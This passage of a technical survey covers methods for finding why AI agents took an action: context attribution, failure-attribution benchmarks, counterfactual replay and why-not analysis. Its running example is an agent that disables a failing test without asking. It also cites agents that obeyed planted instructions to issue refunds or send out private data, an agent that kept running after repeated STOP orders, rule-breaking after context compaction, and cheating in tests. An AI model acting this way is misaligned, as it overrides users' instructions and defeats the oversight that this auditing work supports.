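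Sightline, the tool that Xu and colleagues built, learns from labeled examples which patterns of attention indicate that the model used a text rather than only read it. It needs one pass through the model, which takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. When the same content appeared twice in a prompt, Sightline scored 99–100 at separating used inputs from unused ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored 54–69. An overseer can limit the share of real influences that Sightline misses. With the limit at 1%, it discarded 44–66% of the inputs that had no effect. However, the labels it learns from record whether an output visibly reflects an input, which is easier to judge for a summary or a translation than for a command to disable a test.

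### From the whole run to one sentence

An agent's context builds up over time, and Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, make use of that. They divide a run into components C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which is one observation or one action. They then reveal the run to the model one component at a time and calculate how likely the action a has become:

ψ_i = log p(a | C₁, …, C_i)

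gain of C_i = ψ_i − ψ_(i−1)

A component with a large gain made the action much more likely when it appeared. Because ψ is a logarithm, a gain of 0.69 means the probability doubled.

Next, they look for the responsible sentence within each high-gain component. If P is the run up to and including that component, each sentence s in it gets two scores:

drop(s) = log p(a | P) − log p(a | P without s)

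hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | P)

The drop is large if the action needed the sentence, and the hold is high if the sentence alone is enough to produce the action. Qian and colleagues rank sentences by the sum of the two. In that sum, log p(a | P) cancels, which leaves log p(a | s) − log p(a | P without s). A sentence therefore ranks high if the action is more likely given that sentence alone than given the rest of the context.

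Here is how the calculation might go for the command that disabled test_dates, with invented probabilities:

| Context so far | Probability of the command | ψ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request, with the instruction to ask first | 0.02 | −3.91 | |
| Note added | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.69 |
| Failure report added | 0.08 | −2.53 | 0.69 |
| Summary replaces all of the above | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.92 |
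| Remark that the test is outdated added | 0.80 | −0.22 | 1.39 |

The remark has the largest gain, since it made the command four times as likely. It is a single sentence, so there is nothing to choose between inside it. The summary comes second, and an investigator can score its three sentences:

| Sentence in the summary | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Drop | Hold | Sum |
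|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suite must pass | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.69 | −2.30 | −1.61 |
| test_dates failed | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −3.00 | −2.77 |
| According to the notes, test_dates is flaky and may be skipped | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.39 | −0.92 | 0.47 |

The sentence from the note ranks first by a wide margin. The hold scores warrant some caution because the model receives each sentence without a task.

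Compaction also makes the gains harder to interpret. The method assumes that each component adds to the earlier ones, but the summary replaced them, so its gain of 0.92 measures the effect of that replacement. Some or all of the gain could be due to the missing instruction to ask first. The sentence scores don't measure this effect because they only cover sentences that are present.

### How well the method has done in tests

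Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs of an agent built on the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and used the same model to calculate the probabilities. They designed seven of the eight cases. In one, an agent meant to advise extreme frugality recommended a $1,000 chair. The component with the largest gain was an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. In another, the agent read an email containing a planted instruction and sent private address data to an outsider. The method identified the email and, within it, the planted instruction.

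In a comparison of sentence-scoring methods, the top-ranked sentence was correct in 94% of cases with the drop and hold scores, against 81% with leave-one-out or ContextCite. The unrounded figures equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the difference may be only two cases. A sentence counted as correct if all five human annotators had marked it as likely to have contributed to the action. The test therefore measures agreement with what the annotators found plausible, and nobody checked their judgments against what the model depended on. It also scored only sentences in components that the gains had already selected, so it can't show whether the gains select the right components.

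A much larger test of the gains was less encouraging. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,351 agent runs in which a language model, with human review, had labeled the main cause of one action. The component with the largest gain was the labeled cause in 37% of the runs they evaluated. Leave-one-out did better overall, at 54%. But on actions that carried out the user's task, it found the labeled cause in only 37% of runs, compared with 62% for the gains. The labels are also interpretations of the record, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations. Even so, the top-ranked component needs further checks before anyone treats it as the cause.

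Gains depend on the order of events. If two files contain the same note, the first one the agent reads gets the credit and the second gets almost none. If two texts have an effect only in combination, the later one gets the credit for both. An investigator could average the gains over every possible order, as the Shapley value from game theory does. But ten components can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, most of which would place some tool's result before the request that led to it.

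### When the last step hides the earlier ones

The remark that test_dates is outdated has the largest gain in the invented run, but the agent wrote that remark itself, so the user would still want to know what led to it. An agent often states a conclusion just before acting on it, and this makes the action so likely that the evidence for the conclusion seems unimportant.

In two of Qian and colleagues' eight cases, the agent's own earlier step ranked above the user message it was based on. In one, a user reported a heavy rainstorm, and the agent moved a delivery from the front door to the garage. The agent's update of its memory to "Heavy Rain" and a high risk level ranked highest, above the user's report. In the other, a fitness agent recommended gentle exercises to a user with a knee injury. Its earlier reply about the injury ranked above the user's message reporting it.

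Removing text has the same weakness. If an investigator deletes the note from the summary but leaves the remark in place, the agent still has a conclusion it might not have reached without the note. The result will understate how much the note mattered.

Chen and colleagues' results fit this pattern. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found the labeled cause in 85% of runs where it came immediately before the action, but in only 37% where it came earlier. In some of these runs, they also labeled the intermediate steps that spread an attacker's influence and those that carried out the unsafe action. In runs from one source, leave-one-out's three highest-ranked components included, on average, 80% of the steps that carried out the action and 23% of those that spread the influence. The gap was also large in the other two sources.

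One remedy is to ask what made the agent write the remark, then ask the same about each cause in turn until reaching one that came from outside the agent. Another is to delete the remark and let the agent continue from that point, so that it writes a new one or none.

Even the longer runs in this benchmark are short by current standards. They average 7 to 22 components, depending on the source, and the longest has 97, while a typical SWE-Marathon run has thousands of steps. For a run that long, an investigator would have to choose a small part in some other way and apply these methods only to that part.

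### Agents built on closed models

Methods that calculate p(action | context) need a model that reports the probability of a given text, and methods based on attention or sensitivity need the model's internal values. Many agents run on closed models that provide neither. An investigator can still estimate probabilities by sampling the next action many times and counting how often each action occurs, but this is slow and imprecise. Leave-one-out on 100 parts with 100 samples each takes 10,000 model calls, and with only 100 samples per part, differences of five percentage points can easily be due to chance. One advantage of counting is that the investigator can treat every command that disables the test as the same action, whereas a calculated probability usually applies to one exact wording.

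In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) give the record of the closed model's run to small open models and use those models' internal signals to find the source of an action, without calling the closed model. They also require the overseer to say which aspect of the action needs explaining. When an airline's agent cancels a reservation, the permission comes from the airline's policy, but the reservation number comes from the customer's message. Similarly, for the command to disable test_dates, the failure report may explain why the agent chose that test, and the note may explain why it disabled the test instead of repairing the code.

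Their method compares the actual action with an alternative that lacks the aspect in question, such as changing an address without committing to a particular ZIP code. It measures which words in the record most affect the small model's preference between the two, and gives extra weight to words related to the overseer's question. On Liu and colleagues' benchmark, a combination of three small models, with a fourth to settle disagreements, found the labeled source for 64.5% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to read the record and name the source, found it for 60.4%. Ranking by the gains worked badly here as well, putting the source first for 26%, 7% and 0.1% of questions with the three small models.

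The small models were weakest at tracing where a value came from, scoring 37% against Claude's 68%. In nearly three quarters of their errors on these questions, they picked a later mention of the right information. In one run, the agent found the ZIP code 77242 in a customer's order history at step 12 and used it again at step 17, but the method picked step 17 instead of step 12. For a value that the agent copied exactly, searching the log for its first appearance is simpler and probably more reliable.

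It is unclear what the small models' scores measure. Liu and colleagues found that models which often chose different actions from the original agent could be just as good at finding the labeled sources, and sometimes better. They take this as a sign that a proxy doesn't need to imitate the agent. It also suggests that the scores reflect which texts are relevant to an action, whichever model takes it. AttriBoT judged proxies against the original model's scores instead of human-checked labels, and by that measure the smaller proxies did worse. Liu and colleagues say that their results don't establish what happened inside the acting model. A small model that would not have disabled test_dates can still point an investigator to the note, but only experiments on the coding agent can show whether the note caused it to disable the test.

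## Finding the decisive step: reading the record or re-running it

Methods that score the parts of a context explain one action at a time, so in a run of thousands of steps an investigator first has to decide which action to examine. Failure attribution is the search for the step that made a run go wrong. An investigator can have another language model read the transcript and name the step, or can change a step, let the agent continue from there and see whether the outcome changes.

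### Another model reads the transcript

The usual setup for this task comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Annotators read the logs and decided which step to blame for each failure. As *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains, this step, called the decisive error, is the earliest one at which replacing the wrong action with a correct one would have made the run succeed.

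Shah (2026) reports in *Causal Agent Replay* that the best method at the time named the labeled step in only about 14% of runs. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did nearly as well in *ReCast* by picking steps at random. They were right in 16% of the runs by automatically designed teams and 6% of the longer runs by hand-built teams, or about 13% overall.

Accuracy has improved since then. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% for its best combination of methods. Its filter, DuoTrace, learns from successful runs what ordinary steps look like. It keeps the 20% of a failed run's steps that look most unusual, plus the steps directly connected to them, and passes only these to the judging model. The filter raised GPT-5's accuracy from 16% to 30%, and that of CORRECT, a more elaborate method, from 42% to 50%. The shorter input probably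 helps because models tend to find the right step less often in longer transcripts.

Jin and colleagues' method, ReCast, uses a model's internal values rather than its stated opinion. An open model processes the run, and a small network searches those values for patterns that marked the labeled step in other failed runs. They tested it on Who&When, on a similar benchmark called TraceElephant and on *Who&When Pro* (2026), a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Researchers made each of these by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injecting one error, so they knew where the run went wrong without asking annotators. The table shows how often each approach ranked the labeled step first.

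| Benchmark | Random step | Best method that prompts a model | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed teams | 16% | 40% | 45% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | 6% | 24% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent runs | 13% | 29% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One runs | 6% | 25% | 27% |
| *Who&When Pro*, text tasks | 26% | 64% | 91% |

ReCast's 91% is less impressive than it looks because, for that test, ReCast trained on other runs from the same benchmark. It may have learned what injected errors look like as well as how runs fail. For Who&When and TraceElephant, it trained on separate data and was wrong more often than right. The 64% came from GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from July 2026, judging the run one step at a time. The same model scored only 33% when it read the whole transcript at once.

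### More than one right answer

Some answers that these benchmarks count as wrong may be reasonable. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that led to failure in 289 runs. All three marked only 16% of the steps that at least one of them marked, and 56% were marked by just one expert. The experts may have disagreed about how the agents should have approached the task. An expert who expects an agent to search the web first will see an error where it starts writing code, while one who accepts either approach will see the error later.

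For this reason, In and colleagues ranked steps by how many experts had marked them and scored models on how closely their rankings matched the experts' ranking. On the runs of hand-built teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, and a random ranking scored 0.13. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse at this task than they are.

Experts may disagree about a failure because it had several causes, or because one of them is wrong or stricter about what counts as an error. Ma and colleagues found more specific evidence of multiple causes when they reviewed 29 runs from Who&When and judged the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each of which could contain its own decisive error. In one attempt, a lead agent told a sub-agent to click a control that did not exist, and the sub-agent clicked an unrelated one instead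 of reporting the problem, so both were at fault. In seven of the 14 uncertain runs, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the labeled step. GPT-5 named the labeled step in 53% of the clear runs and 7% of the uncertain ones.

Three careful readers of the coding run could likewise each blame a different step: the compaction that dropped the user's instruction, the remark that test_dates is outdated, or the command that disabled it. A better action at any of these steps might have prevented the outcome, so all three could be decisive errors. Under Who&When's definition, the compaction would then be the decisive error, but only because it came first.

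### Causes and coincidences

Better labels would not solve a more basic problem, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) describe in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely occurred in the same run. They cite MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure that researchers compiled from 150 runs. Some of these are failures to check a result properly, but the same researchers often found them in successful runs too. A reader who notices one in a failed run has found a real flaw, but the run may have failed for another reason.

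Counting flaws over many runs can mislead too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp analyzed ActBench, a set of 24,000 agent runs, three quarters of them containing planted attacks, to see whether attacks were more likely to work when they reached the agent through an online service's response or through local files and memory. Service responses carried 84.9% of the attacks that led to unsafe actions, but the benchmark's designers had put the attack there in 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified. After adjustment for the kind of attack and the behavior it aimed at, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files and memory, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. These data can't show which route is more dangerous.

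A model that reads a transcript can make a good guess at the decisive step because it has some knowledge of how agents usually behave. Its answer is a prediction of what would have happened after a correction. AgentLocate, for example, defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would change the outcome, but its judging model reasons about the correction without trying it.

### Re-running the agent from a step

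Shah's system, Causal Agent Replay (CAR), does try it. CAR treats a run as a causal model, in which each action depends on the context and chance, and each tool result depends on the action. The investigator supplies a rule for scoring the outcome, for example 1 if the agent disabled a test without asking and 0 if it didn't. CAR can then make five kinds of change at a chosen step, after which the agent decides everything later afresh:

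| Intervention | What CAR does | Example in the coding run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Draws the action again from the same context | The agent chooses again at step 6 |
| Force an action | Substitutes a chosen action | The agent repairs the code at step 6 |
| Replace an observation | Substitutes a different tool result | The note from step 2 says nothing about skipping tests |
| Edit the context | Changes the history the agent sees | The summary includes the instruction to ask first |
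| Change the policy | Uses another model from that step on | A different model takes over after compaction |

The model may act differently each time, so CAR repeats an intervention many times and measures how often the outcome is bad.

Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The refund command did the damage, but it only carried out a decision from the step before, so an engineer who examined only the command would miss that decision.

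To locate such a decision, CAR keeps every recorded action before step k, resamples step k and lets the agent continue:

effect of step k = 1 − P(bad outcome | step k resampled)

The 1 stands for the recorded run, which ended badly. A large effect doesn't show that step k was the cause, because the rerun also resamples every later step. Even an irrelevant early step can have a large effect, because rerunning from there gives the agent another chance at the step that mattered.

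CAR therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last step at which a new decision could still rescue the run. Here are invented results for the coding run, where the bad outcome is that the agent disables test_dates without asking:

| Resampled from | Bad outcomes in 100 reruns | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4, the compaction | 30 | 0.70 |
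| Step 5, the remark | 50 | 0.50 |
| Step 6, the command | 80 | 0.20 |
| Step 7, the answer to the user | 100 | 0 |

The rule selects step 6. But suppose the investigator could do only 10 reruns from each step, and 2 from step 6 and 5 from step 5 ended well. CAR estimates the interval by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new sets of 10, with replacement, from the 10 results it has. For step 6, about one set in nine would contain no good outcome, so the 95% interval would include zero. The interval for step 5 would not, so the rule would now select step 5, even though the agent's behavior is the same and only the number of reruns has changed.

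More reruns don't entirely solve the problem. With enough of them, the rule will select the last step at which the agent had any chance, even one in a hundred, of acting differently, and that may not be the step to fix. In the table, the chance of a good outcome falls most sharply, from 50% to 20%, when the agent writes its remark, which is a reason to investigate step 5 whichever step the rule selects.

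Resampling also reveals nothing at a step where the agent always makes the same choice. Suppose the support agent obeys the planted instruction every time. Every rerun then ends in a refund, so all the effects are zero and the rule selects no step. Yet deleting one sentence from the customer's message might prevent every refund. The cause is in what the agent read, so the investigator has to edit the context to find it.

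### Dividing responsibility between two steps

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose an agent copies a wrong price, its later check misses the error, and a customer pays too much. Suppose also that each step would go wrong again with probability 0.3 if resampled, independently of the other. The probability of failure then depends on which of the recorded mistakes the investigator keeps:

| Recorded mistakes kept | Probability of failure |
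|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| One of the two | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

If the investigator keeps one mistake and resamples the other step, the probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.3, so each step has an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, but resampling both steps lowers the probability by only 0.91, so adding them counts part of the change twice. The overcount would be larger in one of CAR's ordinary reruns, where resampling the earlier step also resamples the later one and would give the earlier step an effect of 0.91 on its own.

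The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over the orders in which the investigator could put the recorded mistakes back. The first to go back raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 0.30, an increase of 0.21. The second raises it from 0.30 to 1, an increase of 0.70. Each step goes first in one of the two orders, so each gets

½ × 0.21 + ½ × 0.70 = 0.455,

and the two shares add up to 0.91. Shah tested CAR on a simulated run with this structure and a third step that had no effect. It estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and nearly zero for the third step, with a total of 0.909.

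Shah built the simulation used in that test, so the right answer was known. Real agents are harder to analyze because a later action may make no sense after a different earlier one. To keep step 6 while resampling step 3, for example, CAR might have to make the coding agent disable test_dates after it had already repaired the code. The number of combinations also doubles with every step, so CAR has to estimate the shares from a sample. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah has validated CAR only on two simulated models.

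### Testing a suspicion

Nobody is likely to resample every step of a long run. The median SWE-Marathon run has 2,347 steps, so a hundred reruns from each would mean 234,700 partial runs. DoVer and REFLECT combine the two approaches by having a model read the transcript first and then testing only what it flags.

DoVer, the system that Ma and colleagues built, works in four stages:

1. A model divides the log into separate attempts at the task, each of which begins with a new plan.
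2. For each attempt, a model names a suspected step and explains what went wrong there.
3. A model turns that explanation into an edit, either to the plan or to the lead agent's instructions to a sub-agent.
4. DoVer restores the run to that step, makes the edit and lets the agents continue, three times in all.

A suspicion counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents mostly carried out the edit but got little or no closer to a solution. If they didn't carry it out, the test is usually inconclusive.

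One task was to find the scheduled arrival time of a particular train. The model's hypothesis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file, so the edit added an instruction to open that file. The hypothesis was refuted because the agent had already opened the file in the original run, and the new run failed as well. In another case, the edit added an instruction to jump to the bottom of an article, but the test was inconclusive because the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one page. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved how the agent handled PDF files, three runs that had been inconclusive could succeed.

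On the harder tasks, from Who&When, DoVer validated 15–16% of suspicions, refuted 14–21% and left 58–67% inconclusive. On a set of easier tasks, it validated 35%, refuted 24% and left 29% inconclusive. Someone who only read the records would have explained every one of these failures with equal confidence.

A validated suspicion can still be wrong, because a rerun may succeed by luck. If unedited reruns would succeed 30% of the time, at least two out of three would succeed in about 22% of tests. The investigator therefore needs to compare the edited reruns with unedited ones from the same step. An edit can also succeed without addressing the original mistake. An order to leave all test files alone, inserted just before step 6, would probably have stopped the coding agent from disabling the test, whatever had led it to do so.

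Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could repair the same run, so they judge DoVer mainly by its repairs and less by whether it identifies the right step. This suits a developer who wants the system to work but is less helpful to an auditor who has to say what went wrong.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rerun to improve the diagnosis. The method selects a suspected step, replays the run with a repair designed for that diagnosis, and checks whether the outcome changes. If it does, the method compares the failed run with the repaired one before naming a step. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool calls. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the tests also included placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step, which help rule out the possibility that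 any interruption would have rescued the run.

### Four ways to edit the history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a general standard for claims that an agent acted because of something in its history. The investigator should restore the run to a state from which it can continue, including files and running programs, then change only the history that the agent sees and compare the result with an unedited continuation. They describe four kinds of edit:

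| Edit | What changes | Example in the coding run |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Correct statements replace errors | The remark now says that test_dates is flaky, as the note did |
| Provenance swap | The words stay the same but appear to come from another source | "test_dates may be skipped" appears as a message from the user |
| Placebo | Neutral or idealized text of the same length replaces part of the history | A note about code formatting replaces the note about test_dates |
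| Counterfactual injection | The investigator adds an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none | Compaction takes place before the agent has read the note |

Experiments of each kind already exist. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared as their own earlier thinking. Someone investigating the coding run might therefore present the remark that test_dates is outdated as a colleague's comment and see whether the agent then questions it.

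In an example of the placebo edit, *The Memory Curse* (2026) replaced most of the history of a repeated game with invented records of cooperation. One model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, while weaker models changed less.

All four edits leave the files and the rest of the agent's environment unchanged, so they can't measure the full effect of a mistake. If the agent has already disabled test_dates and the investigator removes that step from its history, the agent will find a disabled test that nothing in its context explains. The comparison then measures only the effect of what the agent was shown, with the test already disabled. To measure the full effect, the investigator has to restore the run to a point before the mistake, or repair the file as well as the history.

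### Does the replay match the original run?

All these experiments assume that, without the edit, the restored run would have continued like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measurement of this in the published accounts of CAR, DoVer, REFLECT or *Who&When Pro*. Their own measurements, which involved no language model, show how the assumption can fail.

They used a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, and replaced the agent with a fixed script that retried after each failure. They saved the environment at 24 points and used a hash to confirm that each restored copy was identical to the saved state. Then they restored five copies of each state with the same seed (the number that determines a random sequence) and let the script continue.

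The five copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 of them when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Every restored copy therefore started the sequence from the beginning instead of where the original had reached, so its tools failed at different moments than the original's. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, the copies matched the original at all 24 points.

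The only reliable check is to compare an unedited restored run with the original, or with a run rebuilt by repeating all the recorded actions under the same seed. Comparing the copies only with one another would have shown perfect agreement. Checking the final result would not have helped either, because the script kept trying until it succeeded and always reached the same result.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether differences like these would change a language model's actions. They easily could, since an agent that sees a tool fail may try another approach, whereas the script only retried. Restoring files can also fail without warning. In a second environment, the program at first kept using copies in memory instead of the restored database files.

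### Variation in the model

The language model can also make a replay differ from the original run. Researchers usually replay a run by sending the model the transcript up to a certain point as a new prompt. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested whether this returns the model to its earlier state. As a model writes, the software running it stores intermediate values for the text so far. Given a new prompt, the software recalculates these values and may add the same numbers in a different order. Because computers round each sum, the order can slightly change the result, which can change the model's next word.

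Matteson studied small open models solving math word problems, looking at tokens where a model had nearly chosen a different one. For each token, Matteson had the model continue several times from the original and several times from the alternative, and compared how often it reached the right answer. Matteson then measured how often two replays disagreed about whether the original token had helped, hurt or made no difference. Two replays from the stored values disagreed in 9–23% of cases, while a replay from a new prompt disagreed with one from the stored values in 34–49%.

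Most of these disagreements were between a small effect and none, and complete reversals made up at most about 6% of cases. The errors also tended to cancel out, so averages over many tokens barely changed. But the set of tokens labeled critical was much less stable. With one model, the sets from the two kinds of replay had an overlap of only 0.34, where 1 would mean they were identical. Estimates based on more continuations agreed better.

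These were single tokens in math problems, and nobody has shown that the figures carry over to whole steps of an agent, though the lesson probably does. An investigator can have more confidence in "the agent disabled the test in about 80% of reruns" than in a ranking of steps based on four reruns each. CAR's rule for the point of commitment also depends on a cutoff, so it could have the same problem.

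Matteson could eliminate the variation by switching to software that always does the calculations in the same order. People who use a model through a company's servers don't have that option. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent three recorded requests to such a model again, with the same seed. None of the four replies they could compare matched the original, whereas a system under their own control reproduced all 34 calls. The sample is very small, and they ran the hosted model at a setting that makes its output vary. But Shah notes that replies from hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, and that some recent models don't let users choose a temperature.

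To estimate how likely the coding agent was to disable test_dates, replays only have to produce each action about as often as the original setup would have, not repeat the run exactly. To check this, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend deciding in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then running many unedited continuations to see whether the replay stays within it.

### Side effects and cost

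Some actions are not safe to repeat. If CAR reran the support agent a hundred times with real tools, the agent could issue a hundred refunds. Shah therefore uses imitation tools and leaves real side effects out of scope. Recorded tool results are another option, but they don't help once the agent does something new. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran tasks with the hosted model, 52 of 56 calls had departed from the original path, leaving about one comparable call per run. To study what happens after the agent leaves that path, the investigator needs a working copy of the environment, such as a test version of the refund system.

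Replaying a run also requires data saved while the original is in progress. Ma and colleagues could not replay the logs published with Who&When, because these contain the agents' messages but not the state of the system at each step. They had to collect new failed runs, and adding checkpoints to the two agent frameworks they used took considerable engineering work. The coding run would be easier to replay. Resampling the command would require only a copy of the project's folder and the exact context from just before step 6. Testing the effect of a different summary would also require the full conversation from before the compaction.

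## Why an agent did not do something

The user in the coding run wants to know why the agent didn't ask before disabling test_dates. The agent also didn't repair the code, delete the test or do many other things, and the log has no entry for any of them. An investigator can't look for an answer until someone specifies which missing action the question is about and when the agent could have taken it.

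Every why-question contains an alternative, though people often leave it unsaid. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton: "Every why question thus has an implicit rather than built into it." A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" According to *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), Tim Miller concluded in his 2019 survey of the social sciences that perhaps their most important insight for people who build systems that explain themselves is that explanations are contrastive.

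Philosophers, following Peter Lipton, call what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". The same fact can need different explanations for different foils. The agent disabled test_dates rather than leave it failing because the user wanted a passing suite. That doesn't explain why it disabled the test rather than asking, since asking could also have led to a passing suite.

Naming the foil also shortens the answer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent that takes its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. When asked why it took the card, the agent lists six factors, including that a colleague whose office has coffee was out. When asked why it took its own card rather than a colleague's, it lists two factors, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use that one.

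An agent of this kind has an explicit tree of plans, so a program can find every option the agent had at a given choice. If the user doesn't name a foil, the program can explain why the agent didn't take each of the other options. A language model's options include any text it could write, so the user has to name the foil or the investigator has to guess it. In the coding run, the foil is to ask the user, and the agent's last chance to do that was just before the command at step 6.

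### Five possible answers

Most answers to a why-not question are of one of these kinds:

| Answer | Example from the coding run | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It did happen | The agent asked, but the user missed the message | Log |
| It was impossible | The agent had no way to send a message, or a rule blocked it | Log, list of tools, harness's rules |
| The agent lacked information | Compaction dropped the instruction to ask | Exact context at that step |
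| The agent considered it and decided against it | The agent wrote that the note was permission enough | Reasoning text, then a test of what it says |
| It was possible but never came up | The agent hardly ever asks when resampled | Many samples of the next action |

More than one can be true. The agent may never have thought of asking because it no longer had the instruction.

People often wrongly believe that something didn't happen, as the Whyline's users did. In one session of the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step, and eventually deleted eight emails. A user who noticed only the missing emails might ask why the agent hadn't requested confirmation, when it had done so but hadn't waited for a reply.

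The log can also show whether an action was possible. SPEAR's "why-not" query, for example, lists the actions that a policy blocked. In a harness like Codex's, an agent can always reply with a question instead of a tool call, so the coding agent could have asked.

An investigator needs the exact context at the step in question to know what information the agent had, because some harnesses restore part of what compaction removes. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reloads a project's main instruction file from disk after compaction. Rules that apply only to certain files come back when the agent next works with a matching file, so a rule can be missing at one step and present at the next.

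A second question about Summer Yue's inbox is why the agent did not stop when she told it to. Willison reproduces a screenshot in which she writes "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW" (the agent's name), while it goes on running commands. The loss of her original instruction doesn't explain this. The harness may not have passed the new messages to the model until the work was finished, or the model may have received them and carried on. A log of each context would show which happened.

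If the agent considered asking and decided against it, it may have said so in its reasoning text. Suppose the coding agent had written that it didn't need to ask because the note already allowed skipping the test. The investigator could remove that permission from the note and resample. If the agent still didn't ask, the permission probably wasn't the reason. In the actual run, the agent didn't mention asking in its remark at step 5. This is only weak evidence that it never considered asking, since users can't always read all of a model's reasoning.

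Resampling gives better evidence. If the agent never asks in 100 samples from the same context, the investigator can be about 95% confident that it asks less than 3% of the time. The investigator should count actions by their meaning, since there are many ways to word a question. In a text game described in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent picks option 2, which is to hide from a bear. In an altered scene with a lion, option 2 is to face the lion, so a method that tracks the option number would treat facing the lion as the same choice as hiding from the bear.

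### Putting the instruction back

To find out whether the missing instruction mattered in the coding run, the investigator can add it to the summary and resample. These are invented results for 100 samples from each context:

| Context before step 6 | Asks first | Disables the test without asking | Does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 2 | 80 | 18 |
| Unrelated instruction of the same length added | 3 | 79 | 18 |
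| Instruction to ask first restored | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Note's content removed | 5 | 35 | 60 |

Restoring the missing instruction raises the rate at which the agent asks before disabling the test from 2% to 70%, while adding an unrelated instruction hardly changes it. The missing instruction therefore explains much of why the agent didn't ask, but not all of it, because the agent still disables the test without asking in 15 samples after the instruction is restored.

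When the note is removed, the agent disables the test much less often. It usually does something else instead, such as repairing the code, and rarely asks. The note therefore helps to explain why the agent disabled the test rather than repairing the code, but not why it didn't ask.

All four contexts still include the remark that test_dates is outdated, which the agent wrote when it could not see the instruction. A fuller test would restore the instruction immediately after compaction and let the agent continue from there.

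In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran a similar test on real models. Each agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, did some routine work and then received a request that would break the rule. GLM-5.1 never broke the rules while they were in its context. When it was given a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, but it never did so when the rule was restored to the same summary. The two summaries differed only in the rule, so its absence must have caused the violations.

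The model that wrote the summary may be the cause of such a failure. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries, and in 53% when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model. There were only 15 runs of each kind, but the gap is large.

A missing rule also matters less if the model learned something similar in training. Across seven models, compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, from 0% to 50%. Violations of general safety norms, such as not reading out a secret key, rose by only six percentage points. The coding agent was very unlikely to have learned in training that this particular user wanted to be asked.

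Restoring an instruction doesn't always work so well. In the inbox experiment, restating it didn't prevent every unapproved deletion. A missing rule also doesn't always explain a violation. In the program-rebuilding tests by Salle and colleagues, the cheating began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context. They suggest that breaking a rule may even make a model less likely to include it in its summary.

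### Searching for the smallest edit

The investigator of the coding run knows which instruction is missing. Without such a lead, an investigator can search for the smallest edit to the context that would make the alternative likely. If c is the recorded context and F is the foil, this means finding the edited context c′ that

minimizes d(c, c′) subject to p(F | c′) ≥ θ,

where d measures the size of the edit, for example in changed words, and θ is a chosen threshold such as 0.5. A language model can propose edits, and the investigator can resample the agent's action after each one.

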